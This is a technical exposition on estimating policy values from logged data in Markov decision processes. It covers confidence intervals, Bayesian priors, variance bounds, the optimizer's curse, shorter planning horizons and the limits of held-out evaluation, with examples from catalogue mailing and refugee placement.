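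The reward estimates are consistent with this explanation. Their errors averaged $4.25 across transitions, but the largest error in each subsample averaged $56.30. The explanation would also account for the 2007 intervals having roughly the right coverage at every subsample size, since each interval used the variances from its own subsample. If it is correct, the square-root rule should hold once even the rarest transitions have many records.

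### From a standard deviation to an interval

An analyst with a single log usually uses the delta method as a substitute for repeating the experiment. It approximates the standard deviation of a function of an estimate by multiplying the function's slope by the estimate's standard deviation. The analyst puts P̂, r̂ and the observed reward variances into XWX′, takes the square root of the relevant diagonal entry, and reports V̂ plus or minus two of these standard deviations. The method assumes that V̂ is approximately normal. Mannor and colleagues tested this assumption on the catalogue estimates and found no significant departure from normality.

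Zhu and colleagues later derived the same covariance for a fixed policy by differentiating the Bellman equation, and extended the result to the value of the best policy, provided that policy is unique. Their simulations suggest that the sample has to be quite large for the resulting confidence intervals to be accurate. In a problem with six states and two actions, their 95 per cent intervals for the best policy's values contained the true values only 77 per cent of the time with 10,000 records. Coverage rose to 93 per cent with 30,000 records and 96 per cent with 50,000.

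These derivations simplify how a log is generated. Mannor and colleagues treat the counts N(s, a) as fixed, although in a real log they depend on the path the process took. Zhu and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy never changes, but a firm may revise its mailing rule every season in response to past sales. In *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) allow the behaviour policy to change over time and to depend on the whole history. They prove that the error in P̂(s′ | s, a), multiplied by √N(s, a), still approaches a normal distribution with the same variance as for independent draws, and that the errors for different state-action pairs become independent.

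Su and colleagues' theorem requires that every state-action pair keep recurring, though the gaps between its appearances may slowly lengthen, and that the influence of past events fade. To extend the result to values, they also assume that every pair makes up a fixed positive share of the log in the long run. They prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose a behaviour policy takes an action in some state with probability 1/t² at step t. The expected number of times it takes that action is below 1.65, however long the log becomes. No estimator can then recover all the transition probabilities with growing precision, and no central limit theorem is possible.

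Simulation can replace the delta method. Wang and colleagues use the estimated model to generate artificial logs of the same size as the real one, with actions chosen by the behaviour policy. They estimate a new model from each artificial log, value the target policy in it, and subtract the original V̂ from the result. They use the distribution of these differences to estimate the unknown distribution of V̂ − V, and prove that the resulting confidence intervals have the right coverage in the limit.

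Confidence intervals can have poor coverage in small samples. In one test problem, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 50 points if it falls. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 72 per cent of the time with 50 logged runs from a different policy, 86 per cent with 100 runs and 95 per cent with 500. Resampling whole logged runs, an older form of bootstrap, gave 93 per cent coverage with 50 runs, but its intervals averaged 944 points wide. With 500 runs, both methods gave intervals about 3.5 points wide.

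In the survival chain, both approaches can fail by showing no uncertainty when the estimate is at its worst. If all fifty recorded decisions are renewals, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the delta method gives an interval of zero width around $100. Every artificial log generated from this model also contains only renewals, so the bootstrap gives the same interval.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis avoids this failure because it begins with a distribution over possible models. In an appendix to the 2007 paper, Mannor and colleagues give each row of transition probabilities a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for sets of probabilities that sum to one. Its parameters act like imaginary records that the analyst adds to the log. If α(s′) is the number of imaginary transitions to s′ and α₀ is their total, the estimate becomes

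P̂(s′ | s, a) = [ α(s′) + N(s, a, s′) ] / [ α₀ + N(s, a) ]

The mean rewards have normal priors. If the prior for the renewal probability adds one imaginary renewal and one imaginary departure to a log of fifty renewals, p̂ is 51/52 and the subscriber's estimated value is about $34 instead of $100. The posterior distribution, which describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the log, also gives some probability to much lower values. A prior can also provide an estimate for an action that never appears in the log, but that estimate depends entirely on the prior.

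The formulas for the posterior mean and covariance of V are almost the same as before, but use estimated quantities in place of true ones. If the analyst adds no imaginary records, the covariance of the transition probabilities changes only in its denominator, where N(s, a) + 1 replaces N(s, a).

The Bayesian analysis, however, adds the bias term to the estimate, whereas the classical analysis subtracts it. Suppose 45 of 50 recorded decisions are renewals, so that p̂ = 0.9 and V̂ = $9.17. In the classical analysis, V̂ is on average $1.36 above V, so a correction would lower the estimate to about $7.80. In the Bayesian analysis, the posterior mean of V is about $1.34 above V̂, so the estimate should rise to about $10.50.

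Both calculations are right. The classical one fixes the true p and averages over possible logs, while the Bayesian one fixes the log and averages over possible values of p. Because V curves upwards as a function of p, variation in either the estimated or the true p raises the average of V. The two corrected figures differ by $2.70, less than even the approximate standard deviation of $3.5, and the difference shrinks like 1/N. An analyst therefore gains little from correcting the bias of a fixed policy's estimate. Mannor and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2004, on the simpler ground that the noise is typically much larger than the bias.

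### Could another estimator do better?

Much of the noise comes from the limited information in the log, and a different estimator can't remove it. The evidence is a lower bound on variance by Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They used the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical result that limits how precisely any unbiased estimator can recover a quantity from a given amount of data. They considered tasks of a fixed length with a single reward at the end and no discounting. Leaving out a term for the starting state, the variance of any unbiased estimate from n logged runs is at least

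(1/n) Σₜ E[ ( d(sₜ, aₜ) / b(sₜ, aₜ) )² Var( V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ) ]

Here d and b are the probabilities that the target and behaviour policies, respectively, reach the state and action at step t, and the expectation is over logged runs. The variance on the right comes from the process's own randomness. The log contains a limited number of draws of the next state, and no calculation can extract more information about the transition probabilities than those draws contain. The squared ratio makes the bound larger when the target policy often reaches states and actions that the behaviour policy seldom reached.

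Wang and colleagues show that the variance of the model-based estimate approaches the Cramér–Rao bound as the log grows, so in large samples no unbiased estimator can have lower variance without further knowledge of the process. A plain average of returns generally has higher variance, even when the logged policy is the one under evaluation, because it uses each run as a whole, whereas the model pools the records of all runs that passed through the same state. Some popular methods that don't build a model give exactly the same estimate as the model-based one when states and actions are few enough to list individually. Wang and colleagues mention fitted Q-evaluation, which works backwards from the end of the task by regression, and Pananjady and Wainwright mention least-squares temporal-difference learning, which solves for the values directly.

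The bound depends on the analyst's assumptions. Jiang and Li also derive a version without the Markov assumption, in which the whole history counts as the state. The ratio d/b is then the product of the ratios of action probabilities at every step so far. Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random and the target policy always picks the same one. After ten steps, the average squared ratio is 1,024. In the Markov version, it is 2 at each step if all histories of the same length lead to the same state. The Markov assumption can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed, if it is true.

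For the survival chain, the Cramér–Rao bound equals the approximate standard deviation in the earlier table. The model-based estimate's error is very close to this bound with 5,000 decisions but far above it with 50, so there is room for improvement in small samples. The bound doesn't apply to biased estimators, and a good prior can reduce total error even though it adds some bias. For example, a publisher who knows from other magazines that renewal rates never exceed 95 per cent can rule out the $100 estimate. Jiang and Li caution, however, that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible.

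## Why does a policy chosen by optimisation look better than it is?

Firms and hospitals usually want to find a better policy rather than value one fixed in advance, so the analyst searches the estimated model for the policy with the highest value and reports that value. A policy can have the highest estimated value because it is good or because the errors in the log happen to favour it, and usually both contribute. The reported value is therefore too high on average, even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

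### The proof, and the size of the effect

Suppose an analyst has k options with true values V₁, …, Vₖ and unbiased estimates V̂₁, …, V̂ₖ. In any log, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate of option i. The same must hold on average, so E[maxⱼ V̂ⱼ] ≥ E[V̂ᵢ] = Vᵢ. This is true for every i, including the best option, which gives

E[ maxⱼ V̂ⱼ ] ≥ maxᵢ Vᵢ

The inequality is strict if another option's estimate could beat the best option's. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same result from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its data.

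What the analyst actually gets is the true value of the selected option, which may not be the best one. Smith and Winkler call the average gap between the selected option's estimate and its true value the expected disappointment. It has two parts:

expected disappointment = ( E[max V̂] − max V ) + ( max V − E[true value of the selected option] )

The first bracket is the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best value available. The second is the true loss from sometimes selecting the wrong option. Neither can be negative, so the disappointment is at least as large as the true loss.

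In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Because the options are equally good, choosing any of them loses nothing, and the whole 0.85 is overestimation. If the true values differ, the best option has the highest estimate more often, and the average overestimate shrinks.

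| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of selecting the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper gave much smaller figures, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, which they attributed to a simulation error. The withdrawn figures match the first bracket alone, so the simulation apparently compared the winning estimate with the best option's true value and omitted the loss from selecting a worse option.

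The inflation grows slowly with the number of options. If all options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.56σ for two options, 1.54σ for ten, 2.51σ for a hundred and 3.24σ for a thousand. For k options, the average excess is at most σ√(2 ln k), even if the errors are not independent.

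### What dynamic programming does with the errors

Mannor and colleagues applied the argument to a decision process with one state and two actions, both of which earn rewards that average zero. With N records of each action and rewards of unit variance, each action's estimated mean reward, r̂, is approximately normal with mean zero and variance 1/N. The optimiser picks the action with the larger estimate, which averages 0.56/√N, or 0.056 per step with a hundred records of each action. If the process continues indefinitely and γ = 0.98, discounting multiplies this overestimate by 1/(1 − γ) = 50, so the model values the policy at 2.8 on average, although its true value is 0.

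Having many states does not make the errors cancel. Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains why, using a decision tree in which chance first picks a group and the analyst then picks one of two options for that group. Choosing the option with the higher estimate in each group is sensible, but averaging those winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. The error in each winning estimate is positive on average, so adding more groups reduces the noise in the average but not the inflation.

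Dynamic programming, the standard way of computing an optimal policy, makes such a selection in every state. It solves

V̂(s) = maxₐ [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ]

The maximum on the right favours actions whose rewards or transition probabilities the log overstates, so V̂(s) is too high on average. The same equation uses V̂(s) to value every state that can lead to s, which passes the overestimate back to those states. An action's value there is inflated further if the log also overstates its chance of reaching s.

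With two actions in each of the catalogue firm's 64 states, the search covers 2⁶⁴ policies, or about 18 billion billion. But their errors are far from independent, because all the policies draw on the same 128 state-action pairs. In a simplified version of the problem, customers spread evenly over the 64 states whatever the firm does, both actions are equally good everywhere, and the firm has to estimate only the rewards, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The estimate for a fixed policy averages 64 of these errors, so its standard deviation is σ/8 per step. The optimised policy takes the larger of two estimates in every state, which inflates its estimated value by an average of 0.56σ per step, or 4.5 of the fixed policy's standard deviations. If the errors of all 2⁶⁴ policies were independent, the inflation would be about nine standard deviations.

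Optimisation can turn an estimate with negligible bias into one that is almost certainly too high. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result that, for any sample size, the estimated maximum over policies is biased upwards even if the evaluation of each policy is unbiased. More data reduces this inflation, but where actions are equally good it falls only like 1/√N, whereas the bias of a fixed policy's estimate falls like 1/N. Where one action is clearly better, the optimiser soon selects it in nearly every log, and the inflation disappears much faster. Much of the inflation in a large log therefore comes from states where the choice of action hardly matters.

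### The inflated estimate and the worse policy

Optimising on errors produces an estimate that is too high, and it can also produce a policy that is worse than another one available. Both happen in the two-state catalogue example. Suppose the true chance of bringing back a lapsed customer by mail is 0.15 and the firm knows everything else exactly. Mailing lapsed customers is profitable only if that chance is above about 0.16, so the better rule is to mail only active customers. But the log shows three returns from ten mailings, which would happen about 13 per cent of the time, so the firm decides to mail everyone and expects $30 from an active customer.

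The true value of that policy is $24.14, so the estimate is $5.86 too high. The best policy, mailing only active customers, would have earned $24.65, so the firm loses only about 50 cents by using the chosen policy instead. But it has a serious problem if it budgets on the $30 estimate.

The firm's estimate for the rule it chooses is either right or too high. If the log had shown one return or none, the firm would have skipped lapsed customers, and its estimate of $24.65 would have been right. With two or more returns, it mails them and its estimate is too high. Averaged over all possible logs, the estimate for whichever of the two rules looks better is $1.84 too high, and the average true loss is 23 cents. The estimate for the fixed rule of mailing everyone is $1.43 too low on average, so selection reverses the direction of the bias.

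Mannor and colleagues measured both harms on the firm's real records. They estimated a model from a random part of the data and computed the best policy in that model. They then valued the same policy in a second model, built from the remaining records, and took the difference between the two values as the inflation. Their benchmark was the best policy in the model built from all the data. Its average value was $33.59 at γ = 0.98. The firm's existing policy was worth $28.54.

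When the policy was designed on 1 per cent of the data, about 1.6 million observations, its value was overestimated by an average of around 6.3 per cent of the optimal value. That is roughly $2.12, or about two fifths of the $5.05 that the best policy could add to the value of the existing one. For the existing policy, the bias in samples of the same size was only 0.42 per cent.

In a larger experiment, policies were designed on a random 20 per cent of the data and valued on the other 80 per cent. This was repeated a hundred times for each discount factor. The true loss here is the gap in value between the designed policy and the benchmark.

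| γ | Inflation, as % of optimal value | True loss, as % of optimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| 0.991 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| 0.996 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

At γ = 0.98, using twenty times as much data cut the inflation from 6.3 to 1.59 per cent, a factor of four, which is close to what the square-root rule predicts. The inflation exceeded the true loss at every discount factor, as expected when the estimate for each fixed policy is nearly unbiased. These figures are averages, and results varied a good deal between splits of the data. The standard deviation of the inflation at γ = 0.98 was 1.42 percentage points, so the estimate was probably too low in some splits. Oddly, both the inflation and the true loss were smallest at γ = 0.996, where worst-case bounds on the error are largest, and the paper does not explain why.

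The $33.59 benchmark is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because it is the highest value in a model built from the full data. If the inflation keeps falling at the square-root rate, it would still be about 0.7 per cent, or 24 cents, with all the data. The true loss may also be somewhat larger than the table shows. The researchers valued the designed policy on data that had helped to determine the benchmark, and they note that this overlap tends to shrink the difference.

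Evaluating the chosen policy on separate records can correct the estimate of its value, but the firm still has the same policy. Mannor and colleagues had no remedy for the true loss and thought a general one unlikely, because the loss comes from information missing from the log.

### Planning with a shorter horizon

A partial remedy is to plan as if the future mattered less than it does. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates two discount factors that analysts usually treat as one. The true discount factor, γ, is part of the problem and determines a policy's value. The analyst uses the planning discount factor, γₚ, to compute a policy in the estimated model. Lowering γₚ below γ can improve the policy when the model is estimated, whereas with a perfect model it can only save computing time or make the policy worse.

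They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated processes with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.99. Each action in each state could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and had a random mean reward between 0 and 1. From each process they generated 1,000 logs of each size (5, 10, 20 and 50 runs), with ten random actions per run. They estimated a model from each log, computed the best policy in that model for eleven values of γₚ from 0 to 0.99, and calculated each policy's true value at γ = 0.99.

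An intermediate γₚ gave the smallest loss. The best γₚ rose with the size of the log, but averaged below about 0.65 even with 50 runs, far short of the true 0.99. In a related test with 2 to 20 records per state-action pair, the policies' value in the estimated model kept rising as γₚ increased, while their true value rose at first and then fell. An analyst who looked only at the estimated values would always have chosen the longest horizon.

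Jiang and colleagues explain that γₚ controls how many policies the search can choose from. They treat the rewards as known and allow any transition probabilities. At γₚ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (assuming no ties). As γₚ grows, more policies can be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, and every policy that could be optimal before still can be. Once γₚ is close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies can be optimal, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For almost any policy, the proof constructs a process in which following that policy leads permanently to the state with the highest reward and any departure leads permanently to a worse one. Jiang and colleagues describe this lower bound as almost all of the |A|^|S| policies, although with two actions it guarantees only a quarter of them.

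They also prove a bound on the true loss. With rewards between 0 and 1, N records of each of the m state-action pairs, and K policies that could be optimal at γₚ, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

[ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γₚ) ] + [ 2/(1 − γₚ)² ] √( ln(2mK/δ) / 2N )

The first term represents the loss from short-sightedness and falls as γₚ rises towards γ. The second represents the loss from overfitting, which rises with γₚ and shrinks with more data. The bound therefore gets the direction of both effects right, but it is a poor guide to actual losses. Even for the largest logs in the experiment, with about 25 records per pair, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is above 99 for every γₚ, and no loss can exceed 100. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the bound favours an intermediate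 horizon only within a narrow range of sample sizes. When they repeated the experiment, the benefit of an intermediate horizon was much more robust.

Arumugam and colleagues also tried keeping the full horizon but planning as if, with some probability, a random action would replace the intended one. A moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the log grew. Raising the assumed randomness affected the results in almost the same way as lowering the discount factor. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from keeping a plan from fitting the model's errors too closely, and that shortening the horizon is only one way to do this.

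Policy selection can't fully explain why a lower discount factor helps, because it can help even when the policy is fixed. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) used temporal-difference learning to estimate the value of a fixed policy on random four-by-four grids. They showed that lowering the algorithm's discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty on large value estimates. When the log was small, lowering it brought the estimates closer to the true values. It helped most when the log covered the states evenly and when the process moved slowly between different parts of the state space.

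### When a shorter horizon is the wrong protection

The random processes in these experiments probably make the method look better than it is. Each action scatters the agent over half the states, so few choices have lasting consequences. Choices matter for longer in the catalogue example, where mailings to lapsed customers pay off only later. With the estimated return rate of 0.3, a firm planning with γₚ below about 0.48 would therefore stop those mailings. Stopping saves the firm 50 cents per active customer if the true rate is 0.15, but costs it $5.35 per active customer if the true rate is 0.3.

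Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a bound that takes such differences into account. In their analysis, planning over a short horizon loses little value if actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states have similar values. For example, a shop can plan one step at a time if today's recommendations don't affect what customers want tomorrow. Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons are more attractive when the analyst can't observe the full state.

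Another weakness of a lower γₚ is that it corrects the model most strongly where data are plentiful and correction is least needed. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove that it acts like a prior on the transition probabilities, and that this prior is stronger for state-action pairs with more data. For example, planning with γₚ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives the same policy as keeping 0.99 and adding one imaginary record for every ten real ones, where all the imaginary records lead to the same mix of next states. A pair with 1,000 records therefore gets 100 imaginary ones, while a pair with ten gets one. An ordinary prior would add the same number to both, so it would matter most where data are scarce. Rathnam and colleagues instead set the strength of the correction separately for each pair, and show cases in which this works and a single lower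 discount factor fails.

Research on larger problems is consistent with the early experiments. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that the discount factor strongly affects how well offline methods perform on standard benchmark tasks, both with small logs and with large ones where the method has no other safeguard. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner that used a learned neural model to look a fixed number of steps ahead and replanned after every real step. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of them were 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the planner's usual setting. The paper attributes this to compounding prediction errors, which can come from the form of the model as well as from limited data, so the result is weaker evidence about sampling error than the experiments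 with random processes.

An analyst must still choose γₚ without knowing the true process. Jiang and colleagues split each log into three parts, computed policies from two of them for each candidate γₚ, and estimated those policies' values in a model built from the third. They rotated the parts and kept the γₚ with the highest average value. At every log size, the resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γₚ, although the small validation samples biased the individual value estimates.

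## Does evaluation on held-out data remove the optimism?

Evaluating on held-out data removes the optimism that comes from independent sampling noise, but not errors that recur in both the training and held-out samples, such as those caused by fitting the same unsuitable formula to each.

### Designing on one sample and valuing on another

The basic procedure is the one that Mannor and colleagues used to measure inflation on the catalogue records. The analyst computes the best policy in a model of one random part of the log, the calibration sample, and then values that policy in a fresh model of the rest, the validation sample:

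V̂ᵥₐₗ = (I − γP̂ᵥₐₗ)⁻¹ r̂ᵥₐₗ

The optimiser favoured actions that happened to do well in the calibration records, but chance variation in those records is independent of chance variation in the validation records. We can therefore treat the policy as fixed when estimating its value from the validation sample. V̂ᵥₐₗ has only the small bias of any fixed policy's estimate, and the usual formula for its standard deviation applies.

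The two-state catalogue example shows both effects. Suppose again that the true chance of bringing back a lapsed customer by mail is 0.15 and that the firm knows everything else. It will mail lapsed customers if at least two of its ten logged mailings brought someone back. In logs that meet this condition, the observed return rate averages 0.25, and the estimated value of an active customer averages $28.19, or $4.05 above the true $24.14. If the firm then estimates the return rate from ten new mailings, the rate averages the true 0.15, and the estimated value averages $22.72. The remaining underestimate of $1.43 is a result of the small-sample bias in estimating a fixed policy's value, not of selection.

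A low held-out estimate can warn the firm not to adopt a policy, but it does nothing to improve the policy.

### What the split costs

The analyst can't use the validation sample to design the policy. A larger calibration sample tends to give a better policy, while a larger validation sample gives a narrower confidence interval. Holding out half the log makes the standard deviation of the estimate about 41 per cent larger than it would be with the whole log. Mannor and colleagues give no rule for the best proportions and suggest choosing them empirically.

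A single random split can also mislead by chance. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) considers logs in which a random behaviour policy seldom reached a high reward. One side of the split may then contain no successful run, so the analyst can't tell that a far-sighted policy is the best one. The paper proves that in some such problems a single split picks a poor policy with substantial probability, while averaging the validation results over many random splits picks the best one almost surely. Averaging evens out chance differences in how the data are divided, but any chance bias in the log itself remains because every split draws on the same records.

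Cross-fitting lets the analyst use every record for both fitting and evaluation. The analyst divides the log into several parts, holds out each in turn, does the fitting on the others, evaluates on the held-out part, and averages the results. What the analyst refits matters a great deal. The estimator in *Nonparametric Uniform Inference in Binary Classification and Policy Values* (2025), for example, keeps one policy throughout and refits only the auxiliary estimates that enter the value formula.

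Refitting only the model can increase the error if the policy came from the same records. Li (2026) found this in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, a benchmark of rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20 per cent of customers with the highest estimated benefit. The benchmark used a doubly robust estimate, which takes the model's predictions and adds a weighted average of its errors on people who received the recommended action. When Li designed the rule on the full sample and cross-fitted only the outcome model, the average error grew by 16 to 36 per cent in all eight settings with known effects.

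The rule selects people whose logged outcomes were lucky. If the model was fitted to those same records, its predictions already include some of that luck, so its errors on them are small and the correction adds little. If it was fitted to other records, its predictions don't include that luck, and the correction adds it to the estimate.

Li then refitted the rule as well, designing it on the data outside each fold and valuing it on that fold. This reduced the error by 58 to 92 per cent. But each fold has a slightly different rule, so the average estimates the value of the procedure that produced them rather than that of the full-sample rule the firm will use. In the two settings where Li compared the average with the true value of the full-sample rule, the error was still 89 and 69 per cent smaller than the original.

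These results come from a narrow range of settings. Seven of the eight use the same people with different simulated outcomes, and every log is artificial. On three datasets from randomised trials, the original estimate showed no material optimism, so held-out evaluation had none to remove.

### Using the held-out data more than once

Suppose a team tries 20 equally good mailing policies on one validation sample, and each estimate has a standard deviation of $0.97, as in the catalogue subsamples. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 estimates would be $1.81 too high on average. Similar policies have correlated errors, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, but choosing the policy with the highest held-out estimate still reintroduces the optimizer's curse.

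The optimism is greater when each result influences what the team tries next. The simplified catalogue problem from before has 64 equally common states, with two equally good actions in each. An analyst starts with any policy, changes the action in one state at a time, and keeps each change that raises the held-out estimate. After 65 evaluations, the policy takes the apparently better action in every state, as if the analyst had optimised it on the validation sample. Its estimate is about 4.5 standard deviations too high on average. If the analyst had instead picked the best of 65 policies drawn up in advance, with independent errors, its estimate would be only about 2.35 standard deviations too high on average.

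A team can limit this by restricting its own access to the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a scheme in which the analyst works freely on the design data but consults the held-out data only through an algorithm that checks hypotheses against them. If a short description can record the whole exchange, the analyst can't have learned much about the peculiarities of the held-out records. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that such a scheme can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. That is more than enough for a person testing ideas by hand, but an automated search over policies could exceed it. A simpler precaution is to keep a final sample that nobody touches until the team has settled on one policy.

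### Errors that both samples share

Splitting the data removes the optimism only if the errors of the two models are independent. Mannor and colleagues warned in 2007 that the errors are not independent when the analyst estimates the parameters by fitting a formula with an assumed shape, as economists often do, because any error due to the shape recurs in every subsample.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, turn this warning into a general objection. (Their "winner's curse" is another name for the optimizer's curse.) They consider one-step decisions, where the value of a policy is just its average reward. Let R(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − r(s, a) be the error of the evaluation model. With samples that are independent of the policy, the average estimate is

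E[V̂] = V + E[ Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a) ]

If R is pure sampling noise, it averages to zero for every state and action, and the last term vanishes. If R has a systematic part, the term remains. It is also likely to be positive, because the design model has the same systematic errors and the optimiser tends to choose actions whose estimated values those errors inflate. Bastani and colleagues allow four separate samples, one each for fitting the design model, optimising the policy, fitting the evaluation model and computing the value, but even this separation doesn't help.

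Their first construction uses a model that cannot match the shape of the true reward. The action is a dose between 0 and 1. The true reward rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to 0 at a dose of 1. The log contains doses chosen uniformly at random, there is no noise, and the analyst has unlimited data. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin and gets a slope of 99.5.

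The line fits excellently by the usual standards, accounting for about 96 per cent of the variance in reward. It is badly wrong only for doses above 0.99, which make up 1 per cent of the log. But the line is highest at a dose of 1, so the optimiser picks that dose. The model predicts a reward of 99.5 there, but the true reward is 0, and random dosing would have earned 50. Any other sample yields the same line, so fitting a line to held-out data will also give an estimate of 99.5. The held-out records show poor outcomes near a dose of 1, but the fitted line smooths them out.

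Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has only one dimension. With many characteristics and many possible actions, a model has far more places where it can be wrong without losing much overall accuracy.

A more flexible model might seem to solve the problem, but flexible models need regularisation, a penalty or constraint that keeps them from fitting noise. The second construction shows that regularisation can cause the same trouble even when the family of models includes the truth. An agency sends refugees to location A (a = 0) or location B (a = 1). Each person has one characteristic s, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the true average reward is 10s at either location. No policy can do better than any other. The analyst fits

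r̂(s, a) = β₁a + β₂s + β₃as

The correct coefficients are 0, 10 and 0. In the log, the agency sent almost everyone to B, so the product as nearly always equals s, and the data determine the sum β₂ + β₃ much more precisely than either coefficient. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients, which is 50 for 5 and 5 but 100 for 10 and 0. If the penalty is small, but large compared with the share of people sent to A, the model therefore predicts about 10s at B and only 5s at A.

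These predictions are right for almost everyone in the log. But for a person with s = −1, the model predicts −10 at B and −5 at A, so the optimiser sends everyone with a negative s to A. The model predicts an average reward of about 2 for this policy, but the true average is 0. Fitting the model to a second sample shrinks the coefficients in the same way and gives the same estimated gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that the prediction error can fall towards zero as the sample grows while the false gain stays above a fixed level.

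The proof uses a heavier penalty than this small problem needs. For a 95 per cent guarantee, its conditions require nearly a million records, of which about 15,000 come from location A. With those 15,000, an unpenalised regression could estimate the effect of s at A with a standard error below 0.01, and an analyst who tuned the penalty on held-out predictions would choose a much lighter one. The construction therefore disproves the claim that a correct model family and a data split are always enough to remove the optimism, but it provides little evidence about how large the false gain usually is. The problem is more likely to arise in practice when a model has hundreds of rare combinations of person and place, with a handful of records for each, because such a model needs a substantial penalty.

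### What carries over to sequential decisions

For a policy that acts repeatedly, the simulation identity replaces the one-step formula, so small shared errors add up over the horizon. At γ = 0.98, an overestimate of ten cents per mailing date raises the estimated value by $5, about as much as the best policy appeared to add for the catalogue firm.

A sequential policy also has more ways to exploit such errors. In a one-step problem, the policy can choose an action whose value the model overestimates for each person, but it cannot influence which people it encounters. Over many steps, it can also steer towards states whose value the model overestimates and keep returning to them.

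The count-based model, however, assumes no functional form. Each row of P̂ depends only on the records for its own state and action, so if the states are truly Markov and every relevant pair appears in both samples, the policy has no systematic error to exploit. The split then removes the optimism, as Mannor and colleagues said it would. The objection applies most directly to problems with too many states for a count-based model, where the analyst has to use a regression or a neural network.

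Counting can still go wrong in the same way if the states are too coarse. Suppose some lapsed customers respond readily to a catalogue and others never do, and the firm's states don't distinguish them. If the firm used to mail lapsed customers only occasionally, the return rate in the log is an average over both groups. Under a new policy of mailing them every time, the responsive ones soon come back, and the pool that remains is less responsive than the mix in the log. Both halves of the log contain the same outdated rate, so the two estimates agree and are both too high. The catalogue experiments can't rule this out, because they used the same 64 states for design and evaluation.

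### How common is the problem?

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how researchers evaluate policies. A keyword search gave 875 papers, which they narrowed to 111 with a language model and then read in full. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two of these used a model to estimate the new policy's value.

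| Practice among the 53 model-based papers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Valued the policy in the very model used to design it | 35 |
| Cited predictive accuracy in support | 25 |
| Cited stability across subsamples | 19 |
| Held out data to test predictions, but not to value the policy | 11 |
| Reported a confidence interval for the improvement | 9 |
| Fitted a separate evaluation model on held-out data | 4 |

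Most of these papers are therefore open to the ordinary optimizer's curse, which splitting the data would reduce, and the new objection matters for only four. None of the nine confidence intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covers a single journal, and the screening favoured papers that reported an improvement in the abstract. It shows how researchers arrived at their gains, but not how many were false.

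The refugee-placement simulation shows how large a false gain can be. Resettlement agencies must assign refugees to locations with limited capacity, and researchers have proposed using predicted employment to do it. Published estimates of the improvement range from 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues simulated this problem with 43 locations, imitating the American data behind the best-known proposal. Each refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Some people did better everywhere and some locations were better for everyone, but nobody gained more than anyone else from a particular location. Because every location was full, reassigning refugees only changed who got the better locations, so no policy could beat random assignment.

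The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 others. When they used the same boosted-tree model, the type in the original proposal, to design and evaluate the new placement, it appeared to raise employment by around 60 per cent. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, although their ranking changed under other simulation settings.

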